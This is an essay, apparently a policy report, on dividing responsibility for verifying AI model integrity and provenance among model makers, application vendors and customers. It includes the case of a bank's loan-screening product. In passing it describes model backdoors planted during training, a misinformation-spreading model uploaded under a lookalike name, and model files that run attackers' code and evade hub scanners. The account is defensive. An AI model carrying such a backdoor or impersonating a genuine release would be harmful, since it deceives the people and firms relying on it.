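# Who should verify AI models: dividing responsibility for integrity and provenance among model providers, application providers and customers

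## The parties, the files and what there is to check

An AI model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Smaller files specify how to load the weights and how to convert text into the units the model processes. Several firms besides the one that trained the model may copy or compress these files, or train the model further, before it reaches the people who use it. Verifying a model means checking that the files are the ones their maker released and that the account of their origin is true. Firms, regulators and researchers disagree about who should do this. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) framed much of that discussion in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, which applies to models the methods that Google, their employer, uses to protect its programs.

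### The firms in the chain

A model provider trains or substantially changes a model and releases it to others. An application provider builds a product or service on a model and offers it to customers. An AI customer is an organisation that buys or adopts the product and uses it in its own work. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists eight kinds of actor, including much the same three under slightly different names. The others include suppliers of training data, operators of the software that runs a model, and owners of the computers it runs on.

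Model hubs and cloud hosts often act as intermediaries between these parties. A model hub is a website that stores models and lets people download them. The leading one is Hugging Face, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models. A cloud host runs models on its own machines and charges other firms for access.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, sells a finished Gemini application, rents models to developers through its Vertex AI platform and owns Kaggle, a model hub. An application provider is also, as CoSAI points out, a customer of whoever supplies its model. Several firms can also share the work of producing one application. According to Google (2025), developers usually train a large general model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task) and then build the result into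 a product. Different teams usually handle these stages, and they may work for different companies and pass the model on through hubs. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that having so many parties involved makes it hard to determine who is responsible when something fails.

### Three routes to the user

What a party can check depends first on which files it holds, and that depends on how the model arrives.

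Many customers buy a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Their staff type prompts and read the responses. These customers may also have settings, usage reports and any documents that came with the contract, but no part of the model. A firm that made both the model and the application has every file. Otherwise, what the application provider can see depends on how it received the model.

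An application provider that calls a model over a network has its own prompts, settings and test results, but not the weights. The server's operator has those. If the operator is a cloud host, even the model provider may be unable to see the weights on the server. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon Bedrock, explains that Amazon makes a full copy of each provider's software in accounts that Amazon owns and the provider cannot enter. The model provider then knows what it delivered, the host knows what is running, and the application provider has to take the word of one or both. The model can also change while the application provider is using it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months on one test, and reports that users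 had no earlier version to return to. Some providers do sell access to dated versions, but the caller has no model file to check against the date.

Parties that download a model have the most to inspect. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model from a hub gets the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (the file that governs how text splits into units) and usually a model card, a page on which the uploader describes the model. They can keep that copy indefinitely and inspect it whenever they like. They seldom get the training data or training logs, which stay with the model provider, and the provider cannot see what they do with the model afterward. A customer can see the files only if the application runs on the customer's own machines.

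Engineers call such a file, or set of files, an artifact. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts by whether a person can read them and work out what they will do. This is possible with a configuration file or a prompt template, but not with weights, because the model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that no human wrote.

### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

People who ask whether they can trust a model may be asking about its integrity, its provenance, or whether it does its job well and without harm. Integrity means that nobody has altered the files since their maker released them. Provenance covers who made the files, from what data and earlier models, and by what steps. A model can have perfect integrity and an honest, complete provenance and still do its job badly or cause harm.

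A model's files can be intact even when its apparent provenance is false, as in an attack that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. To prove that the attack was possible, security researchers edited a popular model so that it spread misinformation and uploaded it to a hub at an address that looked legitimate. Anyone who downloaded it received exactly the files the uploader had posted, so a comparison with the uploader's own published record would have succeeded, even though the model did not come from the people whose name it seemed to carry. On *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the engineer Mihai Maruseac said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer "Llama" models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a name is not enough to establish a model's origin.

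A model can behave badly without any attacker. A lender might train one on its own past decisions, document every step truthfully, guard the files well, and still get a model that repeats an old prejudice. An attacker makes the problem harder to detect. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine someone breaking into a legitimate training cluster and planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. The cluster then produces valid paperwork for the poisoned model, because the paperwork correctly identifies where the model came from. Tests may also miss the backdoor, since they cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues exclude the quality of a model's behaviour from their scope in an early footnote, which readers who mistake a signature for a safety certificate could easily miss.

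### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. For a text file containing only the word "hello", the hash under SHA-256, a common method, begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, the hash begins 185f8db3. If a downloader computes a different hash from the one a model's maker published, the downloader knows the files differ, but can't tell from the mismatch where they differ or whether the cause is an attack or a broken download. IBM, which signs its open-weight Granite models, tells users to make sure before running the check that the large files have arrived in full and that nobody has added or removed anything locally.

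A bare hash also helps only if it comes from somewhere an attacker could not reach, since anyone who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it. A signature addresses this by showing cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for exactly these files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of files and their hashes, so replacing either the tokenizer or the weights invalidates the signature.

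An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or tested an artifact, for example that model B is a compressed version of model A, or that model A reached a certain score on a certain test.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber agencies, published a voluntary list of the minimum contents in May 2026. For each model, it includes the producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. Whoever writes the bill need not be the model's producer and, under the guidance, should enter the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model file. An application provider that calls a model over a network usually has no such access.

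### A bank buys a loan-screening product

Suppose a bank buys software that sorts loan applications into likely approvals, likely refusals and cases for a human to read. The vendor downloaded a compressed copy of an open-weight model from a hub and fine-tuned it on old loan files. A third party had made and uploaded that copy, using quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster.

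This arrangement is ordinary. IBM's Granite 3.1, which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* uses as an illustration, had 146 derivatives on Hugging Face, many of them from outside developers. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on the site go to models at least two derivations away from an original. The model the vendor downloaded is only one away. In this example, files change hands five times before the bank starts screening applicants.

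1. The maker uploads the original to the hub. It can sign the files, and the hub can check the signature on arrival. On Kaggle, as Maruseac told OpenSSF, the upload software creates the signature and Kaggle's servers then verify it. Chaudhuri and colleagues add a refinement: the person or system that trains a model may differ from the one that publishes it, so a maker that signs straight after training also guards against tampering in its own storage.

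2. The third party downloads the original. It can compare hashes and check that the signature belongs to the maker. IBM publishes the command for doing so and the identity to expect, and labels the feature experimental.

3. The third party uploads its compressed copy, and the trail thins. Quantising rewrites the weights, so the maker's signature no longer fits them. The third party can sign the copy as its own work. Its claim about what the copy came from usually rests on the model card, and, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation shows, the uploader fills in the fields for the base model and the training data. A signed attestation would be firmer evidence, but in July 2026 OpenSSF's engineers were still working out a single file format to hold such statements alongside the signature. There is a stronger check that few people mention. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantisation among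 the steps that give the same output from the same input. Anyone with the original, the same tool and the same settings (and the same calibration data, where the method uses any) could therefore repeat the compression and compare hashes.

4. The vendor downloads the copy. It can check the third party's signature, if there is one, and read the card. It may have trouble even establishing that the file is a compressed one. When the researchers behind *Learning From the Best* (2026) wanted to pick out quantised models on Hugging Face, they found no single marker for them and had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Compressed copies can also circulate under the original's name.

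5. The vendor delivers the product to the bank. Fine-tuning has changed the weights once more, and this time nobody can repeat the step and expect a matching hash, because tiny differences in how the processors order their arithmetic build up over a training run. The vendor can sign the result and supply a bill of materials. If the product runs on the bank's servers, the bank can check that signature. If it runs on the vendor's, the bank can read the documents and try the product on sample applications.

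Every check on this list except the bank's sample applications concerns integrity or provenance. Whether the compressed model is good enough to judge loans is a separate question, and the sources differ on how much to worry about it. Chaudhuri and colleagues regard the precision lost in quantising as too small to cause wrong predictions. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the loss can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning or that sit close to a decision boundary. Loan screening is such a task, with borderline applicants close to the boundary. The bank is safer relying on Cesarano and Monperrus, whose account is later and more cautious.

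It is also unclear who the model provider is, because three firms have changed the weights. The maker clearly qualifies. CoSAI's definition also covers those who "significantly modify existing models for distribution", which may or may not include a firm that only compressed one. The vendor retrained the model but released only a product, not the model itself, so it did a model provider's work while selling as an application provider. Any rule that places a duty on "the model provider" must specify which of these firms it covers.

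The chain is shorter if the vendor in the example does no fine-tuning and calls a model through a cloud service. The model provider delivers its files to the host, which can check a signature or a hash on receipt. The vendor receives only the host's answers to its calls, so it has no file to hash. It can record the name and version of the model it asked for, and send the same set of test applications every week to see whether the answers change. The bank then receives the product and its documents. The bill of materials will probably lack the model's hash unless the host or the model provider agrees to supply it.

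### The questions Google left open

In 2023 and early 2024, security researchers found models on public hubs that contained hidden programs able to steal data or give an attacker access to the downloader's machine. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, roughly one hundred such models were disclosed in February 2024 alone. Hugging Face already let uploaders sign their models with a long-standing type of key, but few did. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspected that the work of managing keys discouraged them.

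The paper proposes reusing methods that had worked for ordinary software. Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, allows a program to run in production only if several people approved its code and an approved, protected system built it. In 2021 Google published a version for other organisations, called SLSA, which sets out levels of assurance about how a piece of software was produced. Sigstore, a free public service, lets developers sign files without keeping a key for years. The paper compares training a model to building a program. The data, training code and software libraries are the inputs, and the model is the finished package, so a signed record of the training can do for a model what a signed build record does for a program.

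The paper notes that the analogy between models and software has limits. Datasets lack the careful version histories that code has, and training often involves improvised steps that nobody records centrally. Rebuilding a faulty model may also cost a great deal of money, whereas a faulty program can be rebuilt in minutes. The paper recommends treating the publisher of any model from outside an organisation as untrusted.

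Near the end, the paper lists eight questions on which it would like the industry to agree. They cover what a provenance record should contain and in how much detail, what format it should have, how and where firms should store, share and verify it, whether to sign datasets, how to protect training from untrusted inputs, and whether a bill of materials or a provenance record would work better. One question concerns a specific party, and is about whether model hubs should support provenance verification as a built-in feature. None is about whether the maker, the application provider or the customer should do the verifying. The body of the paper is only slightly more specific on this point. It says that hubs can check signatures and display a label, and that security-conscious users can check again before they load a model. It then recommends verification in case someone has compromised the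 hub itself, but doesn't say who should carry it out.

Companies have since begun to answer the question about hubs. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. A month later Google, with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released a stable signing library and said that signatures should be verified when a model is uploaded to a hub, when a developer selects it for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for more training. Those checks would fall to hubs, application providers and firms that fine-tune models, but not to a customer like the bank, which uploads nothing and selects only a product. *Same same but also different* (2025), by Google's Anton Chuvakin, restates the 2024 paper's advice for security teams. The maker, the vendor and the bank each have a security team, so the advice does not single out any of them.

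## The case for placing the duty on model providers

Only the provider that trained a model saw the data go in, ran the training and chose which files to publish. Its records are the only first-hand account of those steps, and nobody can rebuild them from the weights. Application providers and customers need those records to check where a model came from, so they cannot check if the provider kept none.

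In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) argues that some firms that sell AI services, perhaps small ones, lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk in what they sell. They need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to "the supplier who is best placed to fix the problems". Brown gives each role its own responsibilities rather than placing the whole burden on providers. But one could extend his argument and say that, for integrity and provenance, the supplier best placed to act is nearly always the firm that made the model.

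The other reason is scale. A provider signs a release once, and everyone who downloads it can rely on that signature. Without one, each downloader has to investigate alone and with worse information. Just 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A provider's mistakes spread just as widely. CoSAI warns that careless storage permissions or weak signing could let an insider alter a model's weights, "compromising numerous downstream applications without detection".

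Firms that promote signing make much the same argument, but they ask less of the provider than it might suggest. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a provider that signs models and a consumer who verifies the signatures. A duty on providers is mostly a duty to produce evidence, which someone downstream still has to check.

### What the duty would require

In full, the duty has six parts.

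- Secure training systems. CoSAI would have the provider limit who can write to its data and model storage, fix every software library to a version with a known hash, and sign each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). The next stage of training would load a checkpoint only after verifying it.
- Data lineage. The provider would list each data source with its version, origin, checksum and size, along with the processing applied to it. CoSAI also wants a protected record of the proportions in which training mixed the sources, because someone who changes the mixture can bias the model. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add licences and decisions: who approved the training run, who waived a rule for a particular dataset, and why.
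- Signed releases that cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.
- Versioned change notes, so that an application provider can tell whether the model it tested is the one it now uses.
- Disclosure of flaws, with a published route by which outsiders can report them.
- Notice of compromise. If an attacker alters a release or steals the signing key, the provider would announce it and identify the affected versions by hash.

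### What providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly survey, is the best public measure of provider disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and consequences. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

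The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The results for the items closest to integrity and provenance are below.

| Item | Result among the 13 companies |
|---|---|
| Size, make-up and accessibility of the training data | 15% of available points on average; eight companies scored zero |
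| How the company acquired its data | 31% on average; only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Earlier models that this one derives from | Seven companies disclosed them |
| Change log | All 13 published one |
| Rules for numbering and retiring versions | At least six companies published none |
| Monitoring after release, including reports of flaws and incidents | 43% on average |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% on average |

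The average in 2024 was 58, and Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a decline in openness. The comparison is weak because they replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately made several stricter, so the harder test may explain much of the drop. They did find some clear reversals. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

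The low scores on data appear to weaken the argument from records, since only the provider has these records. But the index measures what companies publish, and a company could keep excellent records without publishing them. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason companies publish little about their training data is that copyright lawsuits make disclosure risky. Firms that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as firms that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions.

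Downloadable models also lack full information about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

### Who signs

None of the index's 100 indicators covers signing. NVIDIA, which signs models in its catalogue, and IBM, which signs its Granite models, remain the clearest cases of large providers signing their own weights. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature does not protect against tampering between the end of training and the upload.

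A signature in a provider's catalogue may also come from someone other than the model's maker. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows users how to check a copy of Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate, although Meta made the model. The name of that version refers to a fix to tool calling, so its files may differ from Meta's. The check proves that NVIDIA supplied the files, but the user has to rely on NVIDIA to know whether they match Meta's release.

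OpenSSF (2025) says contributors at Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other firms helped develop the signing format. That does not show that these firms sign the weights they release, so a buyer has to check each release for a signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, judges that producers now sign models in practice, with NVIDIA as the example, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual.

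### Open weights and the limits of control

A provider that publishes its weights seldom knows who downloads them. A licence may set terms, but the provider cannot inspect, update or recall the copies. If the duty includes monitoring how people use a model, an open-weight provider can't perform it. Even providers with paying business customers have trouble monitoring use. IBM and Writer reported to Wan and colleagues that they lack information from the firms that deploy their models about how much people use them and for what purposes.

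Defenders of the duty can answer that it should end at the point of release. A provider can secure its training systems, keep records, sign files and publish change notes without knowing who its users are. Anyone can verify a signature, even years later, without a contract with the provider. OpenSSF has proposed making signing almost effortless by having the hub sign each model at upload with the identity of the uploader's account, and allow only authorised people to sign for an organisation. This answer works least well for notice of compromise. The provider can post a warning on the hub, but people who have already downloaded the model may never return to the page.

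I find the answer persuasive for anyone who runs the provider's own files.

Many people who run models on their own machines use compressed copies of the originals, usually made by a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies, from 61 publishers. They asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file, which would tie the copy to the signed original. None of the repositories recorded enough detail to meet their standard. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration file were available, and only a record of the software build used for compression was missing.

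That detail matters because the compression program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that best fits each one. Some builds round once after multiplying and adding, and others round after each step. When two scales fit almost equally well, this difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the stored weights. Two honest people can start from the same original and produce different files, so a mismatched hash does not prove tampering. Repeating the compression in the bank example is harder than Cesarano and Monperrus's account implies, because the same program produces the same file every time on one machine but may produce a different file on another.

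Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. They matched one file using only what the model cards disclosed, and seven on a standard x86 processor once they also supplied the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model. A single compiler setting removed the rounding differences on the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. The gap looks easy to close, but whoever compresses the model has to close it, because the original provider can't. That person's signature on the copy isn't enough, since someone who plants a backdoor while compressing can sign the result just as validly.

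### Providers as their own witnesses

A provider that vouches for its own model is not independent. This hardly matters for integrity, because an integrity check tests whether the files match what the provider released, and the provider is the authority on that. It matters more for provenance, because a provider may have reasons to leave out parts of a model's history.

Model providers can be selective about what they disclose. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, while disclosing its risks could lead to lawsuits.

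One reply is that a duty to keep records makes later outside scrutiny possible. Ojewale and colleagues propose a log in which staff can add entries but cannot alter past ones without leaving a trace. A provider that kept such a log could not secretly change its records after an incident. It could still make a false entry to begin with, or truthfully record a dataset without noticing that someone had poisoned it. So although auditors need the provider's records, this reply does not establish that the provider can do the auditor's job.

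### Whether the duty would discourage open release

An open-weight provider may earn nothing from a download, so each added duty gives it a reason to keep the weights private. Brown cautions that firms in a supply chain have unequal resources and that regulation must account for this.

Signing, at least, takes little effort. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives one command for signing a model and another for verifying it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises the main technical objection, which is that signing time on ordinary processors grows with the size of the model, making it impractical to sign and verify the largest models at every stage of development. This is a real problem for signing checkpoints, but a much smaller one for releases, because the provider has to sign each version only once.

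Documenting data lineage takes more of model providers' staff time than signing does and exposes them to more legal risk. The low cost of signing does not answer that objection. NVIDIA signs its models but declined to take part in the transparency index. Another company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

IBM earned every upstream point in the index, which shows that a company can release open weights and still document them thoroughly. But IBM sells to businesses that want this assurance, and it put the cost of one fairly small Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A university group has neither the customers nor the budget. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far more influential than IBM's, all scored in the lower half of the index. It seems reasonable to ask every provider for a signature,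 change notes and a warning when something goes wrong. There is also a good case for demanding full data lineage from large providers, but it is doubtful whether small ones should have to supply it.

### The bank's loan-screening product

If the maker of the original model in the bank example does everything on the list, the third party that compressed the model can confirm that it started from the genuine files, and anyone can read where the training data came from. The maker's evidence covers nothing else.

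Once the vendor has fine-tuned the compressed copy, the maker cannot tell the bank whether the compression was faithful, which old loan files the vendor used, or whether anyone tampered with the weights on the vendor's systems. The maker's published test results are also for a different model from the one the bank is running.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a vendor fine-tunes a model to draft doctors' visit notes for a health system. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them after visits where the doctor had used the tool. To find out why, investigators need to know which version was running at each visit, what prompts and settings it used, what data the vendor trained it on and how often doctors accepted its drafts unedited. The maker of the underlying model has none of this information. A bank investigating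 a complaint from a rejected applicant would also need records that the maker of the underlying model doesn't have.

A defender of the provider's duty can reply that the vendor became a model provider when it changed the weights, and so must give the bank its own signature and records. Ojewale and colleagues propose that fine-tuning records link the training run to a specific version of the dataset, the approval to use it and the results of later tests. This reply preserves the principle only if "model provider" includes a firm that sells a finished product, and CoSAI's definition may not be that broad.

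Warnings would still have to pass through each company in the chain. If the maker announces that its original release was compromised, the bank will hear of it only if the third party and the vendor both kept track of what they built on and the vendor passes the warning along.

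## The case for placing the duty on application providers

In the bank example, the vendor chose to use the model to sort loan applications and sold the product under its own name. The model's maker doesn't know the bank exists, and the bank may not know which model it is using. The vendor deals with both the hub and the bank, so it can match a warning about the model to the customers who run it.

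The best reason for making the application provider responsible for verification is that it chooses the model. If it can't establish where a model came from, it can use a different one. The model provider can't stop people from downloading a fake copy of its model, and the customer can only choose among finished products. Placing the duty on application providers should also improve model providers' records, because application providers would have a reason to prefer models with signatures and full documentation.

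Car manufacturers already have a similar duty for the parts they buy. A manufacturer buys airbags from a supplier but sells the car under its own name, and it organises the recall if the airbags are faulty. The driver never has to find out who made them. The manufacturer may recover its costs from the supplier, but it still has to inspect deliveries and record which batch went into which car. By the same reasoning, an application provider should check the model it builds on and know which customers run which version.

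ISACA, an association for people who audit and govern information technology, instead compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the application provider to a dealership or rental company, and the customer to the driver. A dealer keeps the cars in good order and passes on the manufacturer's terms, but did not design the engine. Which comparison fits better depends on what the application provider does to the model. A firm that puts a chat window in front of someone else's model resembles a dealer. The bank's vendor is closer to a manufacturer because it changed the weights. The law may treat some firms that modify models as providers.

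The comparison with manufacturers is weaker on bargaining power. A car company writes the specification for its airbags, checks deliveries against it and can threaten to buy elsewhere. There is no such specification for a model's weights, and a firm that downloads a free model usually has no supplier to negotiate with. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people in industry, reports the complaint that firms cannot assure clients that an AI system is secure when their own vendors give them no assurance.

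### Vetting a model before building on it

An application provider would vet a model in eight steps. Starting when it found the compressed copy, the bank's vendor would follow them like this.

1. Identify the publisher and the exact revision. Hugging Face keeps past versions of each model, and a developer can name one of them in the command that loads it. The vendor should record the third party's account, the revision, and the name and version of the original model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the equivalent advice for models called over a network: ask for a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, because the provider can switch the plain name "gpt-4o" to a newer model without notice.

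2. Verify the hash and signature. Since the maker's signature does not fit the compressed copy, the vendor can download the signed original, verify it and do the compression itself. This requires a computer that can handle the full-size model, but it removes the third party from the chain.

3. Load the model without running bundled code. Opening some model files also runs instructions stored inside them, and some models come with programs of their own. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found about 45,000 repositories across five hosting platforms that run code during loading, and widespread confusion among developers about the settings that permit it. The vendor should choose a format that stores only numbers, refuse bundled programs, and first open the model on an isolated machine that holds no loan files. Isolation matters because "safe" loading modes can fail. *On the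 (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in two loading tools, Keras and Skops, that would have let a model file run an attacker's code.

4. Scan the files. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and labels those that pass "Safe", and the vendor can run a scanner of its own as well. A clean result is only weak reassurance. The researchers who found the Keras and Skops flaws also showed that files exploiting them could get past the hub's scanners, and a backdoor in the weights may involve no suspicious code at all.

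5. Read the documentation, licence and lineage. The vendor has two model cards to read, the original's and the copy's, and the original's licence may restrict what anyone can do with the copy. If neither card names the training data, the vendor can ask the publishers, record the data as unknown or choose another model.

6. Test the model on the intended task and compare it with published results. The vendor can start by running one of the maker's published tests on the compressed copy. A much lower score would suggest that compression damaged the model or that the file is not what its card claims. After fine-tuning, the vendor should test the model on past loan applications that it kept out of the training data, including plenty of borderline ones. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who work with existing models, notes that the qualities they must assess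 are specific to the context and often hard to define.

7. Record the model in a bill of materials, with its hash, its lineage and the results of these checks.

8. Repeat the process at every update. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no file declares. A prompt written for one model may work badly with its successor, while the system keeps running and giving plausible answers. The vendor therefore needs to rerun its loan tests even when it has changed only the prompt.

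An application provider that calls a model over a network can carry out every step except hashing, loading and scanning.

### Bills of materials in practice

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list of minimum contents covers seven subjects: the bill itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. A model can have several listed producers, including companies that fine-tuned it, so the vendor could name both the maker and itself. It could describe the compressed copy under the model's lineage. It would list the old loan files separately, with a hash, their origin and a note that they contain sensitive financial data. The vendor would then sign the bill so that the bank could detect later changes.

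These contents come on top of the minimum for ordinary software, which the US cyber agency CISA and its partners set out in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026), replacing a US list from 2021. The G7 group cautions that a bill of materials for an AI system does not provide enough security by itself, and that firms need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Otherwise the vendor might hold a complete record of its model and still miss a warning about it.

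An application provider can fill in an AI bill of materials only with information it has. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined how much of this information public model pages on Hugging Face supply. From 2.9 million models, the study selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It produced a bill for each using an automatic generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, which also scores bills for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

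| Information about the model | Share of the 97,940 bills that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Every bill also had all the fields that the generator treats as required, but these include the bill's own serial number and format version, so a bill can meet the formal requirements and contain very little about the model. The scores may understate what publishers disclose, because an automatic tool can miss details that a person would find in a model card. Since the researchers generated the bills themselves, the results don't show how many application providers write or use them.

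### How developers choose and check models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), the largest recent study of what developers do with unsafe models, found little sign of checking. It searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in a public database of security problems run by the firm Protect AI. It found the names of 3,757 models (22%) in at least one project each, and these names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 GitHub projects. The study also found references to flagged models in over 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face.

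Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers used the models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program, then used software to find recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a check on the model's provenance. Developers often accepted the loading tool's default settings or turned off its protections.

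This method could miss a check that only a few projects perform, or one that a company runs before the model reaches its code. Many open-source projects have no paying customers, so their habits may differ from those of a vendor that sells to banks. Even so, looking up a model's name in the database takes very little effort. Some developers may have adopted a model before Protect AI flagged it, but they would have found the flag by repeating the check later.

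Developers also often fail to specify which version of a model they use, so they may test one file and later load another. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that relied on existing models for their main functions. Only 47, or 12%, specified a model version. In 59% of the projects, the models' names appeared only in the source code, and just 21% listed all their models somewhere else. Most of the models dated from 2019 to 2022, so practice may have improved since.

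Developers tend to keep models in a project once they have added them. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to models and software libraries in 323 open-source projects over 4,988 releases. Models changed in 14% of the steps from one release to the next, and libraries in 38%. Of the individual model changes, 89% were additions and 8% were removals. Developers documented 38% of model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes.

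About a third of the 328 changes that developers explained came from a lack of testing, and developers often responded by adding models to test or benchmark the ones they already had. So some projects examine how their models behave, even if they seldom record where the models came from.

Interviews suggest that reputation plays a large part in the initial choice of model. Seven of the eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and participants gave little weight to vendors' claims. Some also tried models on their own data. The sample was small, and the researchers were not choosing components for products. Peer recommendations also don't establish provenance, because a colleague can recommend a model by name without knowing whether a particular copy is genuine.

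A 2023 study by Wenxin Jiang and colleagues of how people reuse models from Hugging Face found that provenance records there were often incomplete and rarely signed, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Banyongrakkul and colleagues, summarising work based on interviews and Hugging Face data, list provenance among the qualities that make models easier to reuse. Participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 still discussed recording models' data sources and hashes as a new idea, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026).

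The evidence shows that checks are missing at the point where developers bring models into their products, so it is sensible to place the duty on application providers. But it also gives reason to doubt that they would comply, since firms that do not look up a model's name today may not carry out eight steps just because a rule requires it.

### Automating the checks

A company can have software perform many of these checks. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that a model must pass before the company trains it further or puts it into use. The gate receives the model's files and signed claims about them. Some claims concern training, including the data, code, software and settings. Others concern the release, including the file format, any bundled code, scan results and the permissions the model needs.

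The gate first checks the file format and enforces safe loading. It verifies signatures and attestations where they exist, then scans the files. A company that already monitors running programs can add its findings to these checks, such as an unexpected attempt to contact an outside server. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a team that downloads a model for fine-tuning. The model has no signature, and its file format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists fixes, such as converting the files to a safer format or obtaining proof of origin. If the company opens the model in isolation and sees it start suspicious programs, the gate can block it. The gate might also quarantine the compressed copy in the bank example if the third party had not signed it.

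Tan and colleagues have not tested the gate. Their four-page paper proposes testing it on a known type of package attack, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms on harmless models and how often staff make exceptions to the rules. The exception rate will be especially important because few publishers sign their models, so a strict gate could quarantine much of what developers want to use, and staff might start approving exceptions out of habit. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the gate depends on wider use of signed provenance and cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

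### The objection from scale

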